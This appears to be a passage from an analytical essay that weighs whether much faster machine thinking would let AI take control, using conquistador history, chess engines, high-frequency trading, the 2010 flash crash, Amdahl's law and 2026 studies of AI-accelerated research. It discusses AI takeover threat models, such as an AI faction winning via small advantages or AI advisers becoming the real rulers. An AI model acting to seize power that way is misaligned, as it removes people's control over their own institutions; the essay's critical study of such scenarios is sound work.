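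These cases are more informative than a fourth success would be, because the attackers were much the same. Spaniards with similar weapons, experience and brains overthrew the Aztecs in two years but failed against the Araucanians for three centuries. The difference must lie largely in the defenders and their land. The Aztecs and Incas had a ruler to seize and a working system of tribute and labour to take over. Among scattered peoples, colonists often couldn't tell who held power. The Incas had also failed against the Araucanians, and the Aztecs had failed against the Chichimecs.

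Advantages also spread to opponents. Hennessy reports that once the peoples of southern Chile, the pampas and northern Mexico had horses, they held off the Spaniards until the repeating rifle shifted the advantage again. A lead in thinking speed might be lost in the same way if the other side can hire equally fast machines.

### Natural selection and the growth of economies

Two other versions of the argument avoid these difficulties by looking at much longer periods. Vinge's 1993 essay compares human invention with natural selection. Animals, he wrote, often adapt to a problem no faster than natural selection, which tests each variation in living bodies. People can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such trials at far higher speeds would take us as far from our human past as we are from the lower animals.

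Speed is more plausibly the relevant variable here than it was in Mexico. A population of animals moving into a cold climate may need thousands of years to evolve thicker fur, whereas a person can sew a coat in a few days. But the person is using a different method from natural selection, which has no foresight or aim and can't copy a fox's design into a bear. People gained this method without gaining faster neurons. Vinge's example of the sped-up dog also illustrates the difference between a better method and a faster one. So his comparison of people with natural selection is good evidence that a better way of solving problems can change the world, but weaker evidence that running the existing way faster can.

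Human thought outpacing natural selection is a single case, and an odd one to cite as evidence about who ends up in charge. Natural selection never held power as an emperor does, and people haven't stopped it. For example, bacteria still evolve resistance to drugs that took chemists years to develop.

Hanson's version uses measured growth. He divides the human past into three eras according to how long humanity's numbers, or later its economy, took to double:

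| Era | Doubling time | Increase in pace over the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 100,000 years | |
| Farming | about 1,000 years | about 100 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 67 times |

The last column follows from the doubling times. If another era speeds up growth by a similar factor, between 67 and 100, the economy's doubling time would fall from 15 years to roughly two to three months. Hanson estimates when that era would begin from the number of doublings in each earlier one. The number of foragers grew from about ten thousand to ten million, which is ten doublings. Farming had about five, and industry has had nearly seven in the last century alone. If the eras are at all comparable in their number of doublings, he expects any new one to begin within a century or so.

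The pattern is striking, but two transitions are a small basis for predicting a third. The eras differed in how people got their food, how many people there were, what tools they had and how fast useful ideas accumulated and spread. An individual farmer didn't think a hundred times faster than a forager. If the record resembles any measure of machine speed, it resembles throughput. The record supports a forecast that an economy full of machine workers might grow very fast, whether each machine is quick or slow.

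Hanson's figures also describe whole economies, so they don't show who won or lost. He suggests comparing takeovers with ordinary generational change, in which the young regularly overtake the old in ability and take the important positions. He allows that a younger generation might in the extreme exterminate its elders, but in rich countries the old mostly live on savings and pensions, because the law makes the young keep their promises. He therefore advises strengthening the law on retirement and bequests to deal with much more capable descendants. We don't know whether machines would respect such contracts. But people lose control to their children far more often than to conquerors, so citing only Cortés leaves out the more common case.

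### What the record supports

Small advantages can be decisive. A defender who compared the two sides on paper in 1519 would have been badly wrong about the outcome, and Kokotajlo is right that a takeover wouldn't require overwhelming strength from the start. Even critics who attribute the Spanish victory to disease or local allies can accept this. The point is a good reply to the claim that a machine could never gain power because people vastly outnumber it.

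It is less clear that a larger advantage achieves more. One commenter on Kokotajlo's talk suggested that conquest may work like an epidemic. Once an advantage passes some threshold, each success makes the next easier, and the conquest's spread depends more on the size of the territory than on the size of the advantage. The commenter compared this to the very rich, who aren't a million times cleverer or harder-working than other people. If this is right, a machine forty times faster than a person might achieve as much as one ten thousand times faster, or both might fall below the threshold and achieve nothing. The phrase "only larger" would then strengthen the written-out argument less than it appears to.

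The record is also a poor guide to who will win. Hoffman asks readers to imagine visiting the world in 900, when western Europe was poor, violent and backward, and the Muslim Middle East was richer and more advanced in culture and technology. A visitor who believed that the more knowledgeable come to dominate would have bet on the Middle East, or perhaps on southern China. Yet by 1914 Europeans had taken control of 84% of the globe. They already held 35% in 1800, when the Industrial Revolution had barely begun, so industry can't account for all of it. Europeans did have better weapons by the time they used them, but a forecaster could have used the rule to pick the winner only by already knowing which advantages would count and who would have them. Hoffman stresses how easily things could have gone differently.

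The three conquerors also used different methods. Pizarro used an ambush, Cortés took a hostage and then built a coalition, and Albuquerque used a fleet. Kokotajlo imagines a human faction that wins with the help of AI advisers, which have become the real rulers by the end. That is possible, but the three cases don't make it more likely than other paths.

The timing varies just as much. Cortés needed two years in Mexico, while the Spaniards took forty to complete their control of Peru. Who "ends up in charge" also depends on the date at which one judges. Kinkel, reviewing Sharman's book *Empires of the Weak*, suggests that European dominance "may have been a phase, not the endgame". Spain ruled Mexico in 1600 but no longer did in 1900.

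### Checking a historical argument

The same test works for any appeal to history, and it starts with a list of cases. The cases should be chosen by what people attempted, not by how it turned out. A list of "great conquests by small forces" would contain only successes. A list of "expeditions of fewer than 2,000 Europeans that set out to seize land or treasure in the sixteenth century" would include Ponce de León, who failed in Florida, as well as Pizarro, who succeeded in Peru.

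Failures need as much research as successes because they are harder to find. An expedition that starved, for example, is rarely commemorated. Someone who knows of no failures should usually suspect that they haven't searched well enough before concluding that there were none.

The next step is to identify what differed between the winners and the losers. The conquistadors' victories might be explained by weapons, horses, experience, immunity, allies or the way the defenders governed themselves. Several of these factors varied together, so we can't use the cases to measure exactly how much each one contributed. We can rule out the speed of human neurons, because it never varied.

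The base rate, the share of attempts that succeeded, ranges from 23% to 100% depending on which attempts one counts. Kokotajlo's three successes, the textbook's five failures and the failed campaigns against the Araucanians and Chichimecs give three out of ten. Counting Pizarro's two earlier expeditions and the attack on Aden as separate attempts lowers that to three out of thirteen, or 23%. Kokotajlo could fairly object that only attacks on centralised American empires belong on the list, which would make it two out of two. None of these figures is a proper estimate, since nobody drew the cases at random, and an honest report of any of them includes the rule for choosing which attempts to count.

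Testing the sample claim would require a list of contests in which one side thought much faster than the other. Human history contains none, so it provides no base rate. Chess and financial trading do include some.

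## Comparing with chess and trading, where speed has been measured

Anyone with a chess program can give it twice as long to think and change nothing else, which nobody can do with a historical case like Cortés's conquest of Mexico. The effect of speed is harder to isolate in markets, because a faster trading firm usually has better staff and equipment too. But exchanges record orders to the millionth of a second, so economists can see whose order arrived first and how much being first was worth.

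### What a doubling of speed buys in chess

Chess players measure strength in Elo points, a scale that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. Only the gap between two ratings matters. If a win counts as one point and a draw as half, a player who leads by d rating points can expect this share of the points:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With no rating lead, the formula gives 0.5. A rating lead of 400 gives 0.91, or ten points for every one the opponent gets. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) explains that Elo assumed a player's performance varies from game to game along a bell curve. The formula is a convenient approximation to the scores this assumption implies.

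In *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, a thread on a chess-programming forum, Blass recalls that programs used to gain about 70 Elo points from each doubling of speed. With that lead, a program given twice the time would be expected to beat its slower copy by about 60 points to 40 in a hundred games. A thousandfold speedup is about ten doublings. If each were worth 70 Elo points, the lead would be 700, and the slower copy would be expected to score less than two points in a hundred games.

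The history of computer chess gives a similar rate. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) follows chess programs from 1957 to 2019, as the computing they used grew a hundred-million-fold. Each tenfold increase in computing was associated with a gain of 242 points, or about 73 per doubling. The team behind IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had assumed 200 points per tenfold increase when it planned the hardware needed to beat him.

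Some of those 242 points came from better programming methods, though, which were improving over the same decades. The post *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* separates the two effects by comparing the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish, a leading free program. Between those years, affordable desktop processors became about eight times faster at running Stockfish, or three doublings. But the 2013 version needed 32 times as much computing to match the 2021 version, so the better methods were worth five doublings.

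A constant gain per doubling is also only a rough average. Tests of the program Houdini 3 show how much the gain shrinks as the program searches more positions before each move:

| Positions searched per move | Gain from the doubling |
|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 points |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 179 points |
| 512,000 to 1,024,000 | 115 points |
| 2,048,000 to 4,096,000 | 79 points |

Between 4,000 positions and about four million, a thousandfold increase, Houdini gained 1,617 points, more than twice what the 70-point rule predicts. Further up the scale, Stockfish 8 on a fast modern processor gained only about 14 points when it had 90 seconds for a game instead of 45, for an expected score of 0.52. Blass puts the gain for today's top programs at almost nothing. So a thousandfold speedup in chess may add 1,600 points or hardly any, depending on how well the program already plays. The larger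 figures are probably too high, since testing a program against a slower copy of itself tends to exaggerate the gain.

The likely reason, according to another contributor to the forum thread, is that the longer a program has already spent on a move, the less often extra time changes its choice. A program that plays almost perfectly also has few mistakes left to correct. Draws hide improvement among the strongest programs too, and Blass suspects that programs would gain more from extra speed if the rules didn't allow draws.

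### When the faster player loses

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (September 2026) reports how much extra speed a weaker chess program needs to catch up with a better one. The program it describes taught itself in two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards, rented for $43. Using its neural network alone, without looking ahead, it had a rating of 1,658. With 100,000 searches per move, which took under five seconds, it reached 3,251. The last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points to its rating.

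The project also trained smaller networks to imitate a larger one. One of them was about a thirteenth of the size and ran nearly three times as fast, making 186 searches in the time the larger network needed for 64. It was still rated 166 points lower, so the larger network could expect to score 72% of the points in games between them. To draw level, the small network needed 850 searches against 64, a ratio of about 13. A prediction that the faster player would win would therefore have been wrong at a speedup of three and right only above about thirteen.

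Giving both sides more time didn't help the weaker one catch up either, because the stronger one gained more from it. Another small network trailed its teacher by 176 points when each had 25 searches, and by 258 when each had 250.

The strongest human chess players tend to be strong at any speed. Magnus Carlsen has held the world title both at classical chess, where each player has hours, and at blitz, where each has a few minutes. Having less time makes both players' moves worse, and if both think twice as fast, neither gains a rating lead. People also seem to know when thinking longer will help. In 12.5 million online games from 2019, players tended to spend more time on a move when further thought was worth more.

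### Races between trading firms

In some kinds of trading, the size of the lead makes no difference as long as there is one. Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, measured latency arbitrage, in which firms compete mainly on speed because the opportunity is so obvious. Suppose the price of a contract on a US stock index jumps in Chicago. Anyone still offering related shares at the old price is now selling too cheaply, and every firm watching knows it. The fastest firms try to buy before the seller can cancel. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so somebody gets the profit even if all the firms see the news at the same instant.

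Ordinary market data can't show these races because it leaves out failed attempts. Aquilina and colleagues obtained a fuller record from the London Stock Exchange, which supplied all 2.2 billion messages to and from traders in the shares of Britain's 350 largest listed companies, over 43 trading days in the late summer and autumn of 2015. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants competed for the same shares at the same price at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

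There was an average of 537 races a day for each of the hundred largest companies, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). A person who needs a second to react would lose by at least 100,000 times that margin. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly later than the loser's, but random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order.

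Races made up about 22% of the trading volume in those hundred shares. The average race was worth only about £2, and one in five lost money for the winner, but together they were worth about £60 million a year in the UK. Extrapolating to the world's stock markets, Aquilina and colleagues estimate a total of roughly $5 billion a year, with a range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. That is about £5 on a trade of £100,000. They calculate that a market design without such races would reduce investors' cost of trading at short notice by 17%. One such design collects orders over a short interval and handles them together, so a lead of a few microseconds gives no advantage.

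Speed clearly pays, but mostly when a firm is faster than its rivals. Six firms won 82% of the races and had 87% of the losses, largely against one another. A firm that arrives a thousand times sooner than it needs to still collects the same £2. Traders measured these races in milliseconds around 2011 and in microseconds or even nanoseconds ten years later. That is at least a thousand times finer, but no winner's earnings grew by that factor.

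Faster machines took over the work of trading, but exchanges and regulators still write the rules. In the 1990s people on trading floors and at desks handled most transactions, and today computers handle nearly all of them. Lower costs were a large part of the reason. Aquilina and colleagues point out that the winning firms have money and a strong interest in keeping the present rules.

The fastest programs also do very little that resembles thinking. At 103 tokens a second, Claude Fable 5.2 takes almost ten milliseconds to produce one token, about a thousand times the usual winning margin. A language model would lose a London race to a simple rule built into a chip, even though it might be very good at choosing companies to invest in.

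### The crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known failure of fast markets lasted 36 minutes. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the main steps from that account and adds an analysis of who traded what.

Share prices were already volatile that day, and there were fewer buyers than usual. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge against losses on shares it held. E-mini contracts track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* points out that the company could have negotiated one large trade or had someone manage the sale by hand. Instead, the company used a program that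 sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Such a program sells faster when trading volume rises, even if volume is rising because other traders are trying to sell too.

Longer-term buyers and high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts at first. Other firms bought contracts and sold shares to offset them, which spread the selling to the stock market. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level. Within minutes, prices had fallen by a further 5 to 6%.

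At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. When trading resumed at 2:45:33 the price steadied, and it soon began to recover.

Many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at least 60% away from the 2:40 price, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in several companies, but the orders went to other exchanges that had fewer buyers. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, reports that shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the index contract began to recover. By 3:08 most prices were back to sensible levels. The market closed about 3% below the previous day's close.

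Speed does not explain all of this, because the main sale ran for 13 minutes before the pause. A person watching the price would have had time to stop it, but the fund had chosen a program that took no account of price. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the high-frequency traders kept trading in the same pattern as on the previous three days. The trouble was partly the size of the sale, since one seller wanted to sell 75,000 contracts and all the firms that made a business of buying and quickly reselling never held more than 6,000 between them.

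### Price jumps too fast for people

Smaller failures do happen too quickly for anyone to step in. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden jumps. They counted a jump when a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8% in total, all in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 cases, roughly a dozen per trading day.

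Most people need about a second to notice something and act on it, and the researchers cite 650 milliseconds for a chess grandmaster to realise that her king is in checkmate. Price jumps that lasted longer than a second followed the same statistical pattern as ordinary price movements, in which small changes are common and large ones progressively rarer. When the researchers included shorter jumps, the pattern broke down, at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for upward spikes. They concluded that the market enters an "all-machine phase" once people can no longer take part.

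Their explanation is that fast programs have to be simple, so many of them do the same thing. In their model, each trader follows rules based on the last m price moves, and there are 2^(m+1) distinct rules. If traders look at only three past moves, there are 16 rules, so a thousand traders average about 60 to a rule. With ten past moves there are 2,048 rules, so most traders act alone. Doubling the number of traders roughly doubles the size of price swings in a crowded market, but raises it by only about 40% in an uncrowded one. In the later published version, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) stress that faster trading can produce new behaviour as well as speed up the old.

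Other researchers have explained the same kind of jump without any special machine phase. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) attributes the jumps to US trading rules that protect only the best price on each exchange, and to the splitting of trade among many exchanges. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) counted 526 jumps in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021 among 100 heavily traded US shares. Most came just after the main session opened or closed, when there were few standing orders. The largest jumps often came with small trades, which suggests that traders had cancelled their orders and left a gap in the available prices, so the next purchase or sale moved the price sharply. People can cancel orders too, so this explanation hardly depends on whether people or machines were trading.

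Henrichs and colleagues have better evidence on causes because they examined the prices on offer around each jump, whereas Johnson and colleagues inferred the role of machines largely from timing. On either account, the jump is over before a person can respond, so speed can keep people from intervening in a failure even when it didn't cause the failure.

### What an observer could have said beforehand

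A well-informed observer in April 2010 could have predicted with some confidence that faster traders would make money from slower ones, because the exchange's rules reward whoever arrives first. She could also have predicted that prices would at some point collapse too fast for people to sort out. The Chicago exchange evidently expected this, since it already had its five-second pause in place. Economists had also published models of such a collapse. Kirilenko and colleagues describe one from 2008 in which a sudden excess of sell orders overwhelms the firms that normally buy, and the market crashes without any bad news.

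She couldn't have predicted the day, or that the trigger would be one fund's hedge and a setting of 9%, or that Accenture shares would sell for a cent. Experts couldn't fully agree on the trigger even afterwards. The data firm Nanex argued that the fund's program never sold directly to waiting buyers, while two other researchers found that about half its orders did. The dates of the later jumps were no easier to predict. About a third of those that Henrichs and colleagues counted for 2021 happened on 28 January, nearly all of them in American Airlines shares during a scramble by traders who had bet on falling prices.

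Predictions could be more exact for chess than for markets. One can foresee a win in chess without foreseeing the moves, and the Deep Blue team also had measurements of how playing strength depended on speed, so it could work out roughly how much hardware it needed. Nobody had such measurements for markets, and there may not be a simple relation to find. *A new sociology of humans and machines*, a review that draws on high-frequency trading among other cases, holds that nobody can deduce what a mixed group will do from the behaviour of the people or the machines alone. A firm that tests a new AI trading agent by itself would therefore learn only part of how the agent will behave among thousands of others.

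### How far the comparison carries

Chess and trading are unusually favourable to a fast thinker. The rules stay fixed, so a program can keep using what it has learned. Results also come quickly. A chess game lasts hours at most, and Aquilina and colleagues could judge whether a race had been profitable from the price one second later. Someone negotiating a treaty may wait years to learn whether a clause was a mistake, however fast they think. Both tasks are also narrow. A program rated 3,251 at chess can't use that skill to gain money or control anything outside the game. If speed brings only modest or shrinking gains under such favourable conditions, the sample claim can't simply rest on an assumption of large gains elsewhere. Those gains may still be large if Hutter is right that people are far from the limits of what thinking can do.

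Trading can also be paused. After the regulators' preliminary findings, a member of the futures commission called for "deep breath mechanisms" that would briefly stop trading in a more standardised way (Chilton, in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*). Accenture's one-cent trades show why a common standard matters, because when one exchange slowed trading in the share, orders went to other exchanges. In June 2010 the securities regulator approved a rule that paused trading in a large company's shares on every US exchange for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. The joint advisory committee did not publish its wider recommendations until February 2011, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

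People who need months to agree on a rule can still restrain machines that act in microseconds, if they agree on the rule in advance and a machine applies it. This works on an exchange because the exchange's own computers carry out the trades and can block them. Aquilina and colleagues count more than 50 other venues where US shares trade, so a halt works fully only if it covers those too. It is less clear what could enforce such a rule on an army or a government budget.

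## Estimating how much thinking speed shortens a whole project

A chess program's work is done once it picks a move, but most projects also have bottlenecks, parts that faster thinking doesn't shorten, such as the trials required for a new drug. The most dramatic forecast based on machine speed assumes that projects have no bottlenecks.

### The speed explosion

Yudkowsky made that forecast in a 1996 essay, *Staring at the Singularity*. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes it as a short version of an argument he calls the "speed explosion". It starts from the fact that computers had been doubling in speed at regular intervals. Yudkowsky put this down to the engineers' work: "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work." Once machines can do that work as well as people, the first doubling takes them two years as well. But then they run twice as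 fast, so they get through the next two years' worth of work in one calendar year, and the next in six months:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4 years

The sum never passes four years, because each doubling takes half of the remaining time. After fourteen doublings, the machines run 16,384 times faster than at the start, well past the figure in the sample claim, and only about two hours of the four years remain. Under this argument, infinitely many more doublings happen in those two hours.

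Chalmers traces the argument to Solomonoff's 1985 paper, though the growth there comes mostly from adding machine researchers, which Chalmers calls a "population explosion". In Yudkowsky's version, the growth comes from speed alone. This version assumes that everything engineers do in those two years is thinking, so that all of it takes less time when the thinker speeds up.

Suppose instead that each new generation of chips takes three months to manufacture, whoever designed it. The first doubling still takes two years, with 21 months of thinking and three of manufacturing. The thinking time halves with every generation but the manufacturing time doesn't, so the later doublings take a little over three months each, and the machines never reach infinite speed. They reach a ten-thousand-fold speedup after about seven years. If each generation took a year to manufacture, they would need about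 sixteen.

So even a small bottleneck keeps the forecast from reaching infinity. The predicted growth is still very fast, though, since doubling every three months means a sixteenfold increase every year.

Chalmers argues that the doubling must also have a physical limit if current physics is right, or even if energy is merely finite. He doubts that human brains are anywhere near that limit, so he thinks speed could still go far beyond the human level in a relatively short time. He is more sceptical about using hardware trends to predict when human-level AI will arrive, because he thinks the main obstacle is finding the right software. In his essay, Yudkowsky had predicted a singularity by 2021. The essay was labelled "obsolete" by 2010, and Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky no longer endorses the date or the argument from hardware trends in his later work.

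### Amdahl's formula

Computer engineers have a standard way to work out what a partial speedup is worth. They call it Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the underlying argument in 1967 about programs of which only a part could run faster. It works just as well for projects. Let p be the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, and s the speedup factor for that thinking. If the project used to take one unit of time, the thinking now takes p/s and everything else still takes 1 − p. The whole project therefore speeds up by

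total speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The measured factors for the office assignment ran from about 40 to 500, depending on the hardware and on what one timed. Here is what those factors, and the sample claim's ten thousand, would do for three kinds of project:

| Share of time spent thinking | 40 times faster | 500 times faster | 10,000 times faster | Limit at infinite speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
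| 0.5 | 1.95 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 29 | 83 | 99 | 100 |

A ten-year project that is half thinking would take five years and about four hours with the ten-thousand-fold machine. If thinking took up nine tenths of the time, the project would take a year and about eight hours. Expecting ten thousand times as much progress from a machine that thinks ten thousand times faster means assuming that p is almost exactly 1. Even for a 5,000-fold speedup, all the work in the ten years apart from thinking would have to fit into about nine hours.

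Most of the table also changes little with the machine's thinking speed, which is the number people argue about. A project that is half thinking takes almost the same time whether the machine thinks 40 or 10,000 times faster than a person. The share of time spent thinking matters far more, but hardly any forecasts include it.

That share is the fraction of the project's calendar time during which it can't proceed until somebody has thought something through, not the fraction of wages or effort that goes to thinking. If a team plans its next trial while the current one is still running, the planning adds no time to the project, so doing it ten thousand times faster saves none.

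One can also run the formula backwards to estimate how much of the original time went to producing text. In the Cerebras test of office assignments, text came out up to 14 times faster, but the work finished only 5.6 times faster. If text came out 14 times faster throughout, producing it must have taken about 88% of the original time. Even the fastest chip could then have made the work at most about 8.7 times faster, unless the remaining 12% was also shortened.

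### The argument over bottlenecks

In 2008, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, wrote the best-known attack on forecasts based on thinking speed. He gave the name "thinkism" to the mistaken belief that one can solve a problem just by thinking hard enough. Kelly argued that nobody could work out how a cell ages just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers. Someone has to run experiments on cells, and thinking faster doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. He also argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He accepted that a computer can simulate a cell much faster than the cell lives, but said people would still have to test the simulation against real cells, at the speed those cells live. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, quotes him at length.

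The philosopher Max More made a related argument in 1998. He said that a very fast mind of human quality would still have to wait for its experiments, and would need money and the cooperation of companies and colleagues who think at the ordinary rate. He thought that a few such minds would change little, and that millions working together would bring impressively quick improvements but no sudden break. His example was office computers, which businesses used for decades with little sign of higher productivity, because the gains came only after companies had reorganised their work.

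Hanson, writing in the same year, objected to the idea that speed must lead to ever faster growth. Completing calculations sooner lowers the cost of some kinds of production once, he argued, so the economy jumps once and then carries on growing at its former rate. Defenders of the speed explosion would answer that some of the extra output is better thinking machines, so one jump causes the next. Hanson's reply was that people make the easy improvements first. Computers had made chip engineers far more productive for decades without speeding up the rate at which chips improved, because the chips had become harder to design. (His own forecast of an economy that doubles in months doesn't contradict this, as it can rest on a growing number of machine workers.)

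In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, accepted much of the argument that bottlenecks limit the speedup, citing slow cells and equipment, missing data, laws, human habits, and the limits of physics. But he still expected AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, a speedup of about tenfold. That is the most the formula allows when a tenth of the work can't be sped up. Amodei thought these limits would restrict progress heavily at first, and that AI would find ways around them over time.

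This last point is the main weakness of Amdahl's formula, which assumes that the fast thinker does the same project in the same way. *Think Twice* lists four ways in which a cleverer or faster researcher could shorten the experiments themselves: run each one faster, run them more efficiently, run many side by side, or choose more useful ones to begin with. If such changes make the non-thinking part b times shorter, the formula becomes

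total speedup = 1 / ((1 − p)/b + p/s)

Suppose half of a project's time is spent thinking, and a machine thinks ten thousand times faster than a person. Halving the time spent on experiments then raises the total speedup from about 2 to about 4, and cutting it to a hundredth raises the speedup to almost 200. So two people who disagree about whether machines will transform biology within a few years may agree about the share of the work that is thinking (p) and the speed of the machine (s), but disagree about how much the experiments can be shortened (b).

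*Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn as much from ten experiments as a lesser one learns from a thousand. This would save a lot of time if the thousand had to run one after another. If a laboratory robot could run them side by side, doing only ten would save money but almost no time. Some experiments also can't be shortened much. A trial that has to show that patients are still healthy after five years takes five years, unless somebody finds an earlier sign that predicts the result and persuades a regulator to accept it.

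The essay is more convincing when it argues that the lack of an idea has often held up an invention, in some cases for centuries. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight came only in 1783. People had lenses more than two thousand years before anyone made a microscope good enough to discover cells. However, these examples come from hindsight, and there is no matching list of inventions that failed to appear because a material or a measurement was missing.

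Its other historical example, the Second World War, is weaker. *Think Twice* argues that innovation ran perhaps three or four times faster than usual during the war, and credits the war with radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear power and general-purpose computers, but radar and the jet engine date from the 1930s. It attributes the speedup to military money, more scientists, harder work and larger groups of brilliant people, all of which a government can supply without anyone thinking faster. The war does show that a society can overcome bottlenecks when it is willing to spend enough.

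In Astral Codex Ten's list of AI opinions, Scott Alexander gives another reason to expect limits. New technology normally comes from tinkering, which requires many people to use the previous generation of technology. If each generation takes more than a year to spread, no intelligence could get through a hundred generations in one year. But he also points out that the world now discovers more in a year than it did in the whole century after 4100 BC, so the limits on tinkering, whatever they are, have loosened a great deal before.

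### What happened to research at Anthropic

For a long time, people could argue only from analogies about how much faster thinking shortens a project. In 2026, fast machines do much of the thinking in at least one large project, the development of AI itself.

From August to October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The blogger thezvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. On an index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 ran at 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR was confident that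 faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but stressed how uncertain that share is.

The staff's estimates were much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, people who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI.

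Both figures could be right. If a twelvefold speedup applies to about 55% of research time and the rest keeps its old pace, Amdahl's formula gives an overall speedup of about twofold. The other 45% might be training runs, experiments waiting for free chips, and meetings.

But the polls may also be wrong. METR regarded them as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and because one person's gain isn't the company's. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the summary of METR's 2025 trial, which gave its researchers good reason to distrust such answers. In the trial, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed or forbidden at random. Afterwards the programmers believed the tools had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with the tools. The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown is out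 of date, but people may be no better now at judging how much time a tool has saved them.

Measuring output instead of asking people doesn't settle the question either, because the same increase in output can come from a research process with many bottlenecks or one with few. In July, METR (2026) considered two possible explanations for Anthropic's researchers producing eight times as much code. AI may have made coding at least 23 times faster, but extra code was of little use without more of everything else, so the researchers moved their time to other bottlenecks. At exactly 23 times, they would have spent only about a third as much time on code as before. Alternatively, AI may have sped up coding much less, but extra code was very valuable, so the researchers kept writing more of it.

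On the whole, METR's assessment supports the view that bottlenecks currently limit how much faster thinking speeds up a project. Anthropic's best public model writes roughly 40 times faster than a quick typist, and Anthropic's staff feel 12 times more productive, but the company's rate of progress has only doubled.

METR's assessment is much less reassuring about the future. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR also looked for limits in algorithms, computing and data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. It found no significant ones, though its view changed several times and it isn't confident of the result. Anthropic removed this analysis from the public version, along with most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.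 In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, arguing that the details would show others how to go faster. His worry is reasonable, but the removal leaves outsiders unable to check the part of the assessment most relevant to this debate.

Hanson would also expect a single doubling. If a new tool makes researchers twice as productive, progress runs at twice the old rate and stays there. If the rate kept doubling, as a speed explosion requires, that would be evidence against his argument. One year of data can't show whether the rate will keep doubling.

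We also can't credit the doubling to speed alone, because the models became better too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of capability, and identified reasoning models as the cause. Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, so they take longer over a question than their predecessors did. The number of copies also rose. Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, guesses that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing as an ordinary customer can use. A company with enough copies of a slower model of the same quality might have seen much the same acceleration.

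### Fewer and better experiments

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured something close to b, the factor by which a better researcher shortens the experiments. Each model tested worked on eight open-ended problems of the kind that AI developers work on. It designed the experiments and interpreted the results, but the same separate coding agent always ran them, so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on an H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time.

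Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt at each as the standard. A researcher who reaches the same score with half as much computing, measured over experiments run one after another, gets a rating of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per attempt. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight problems, but even the low end is above the human standard of 1.

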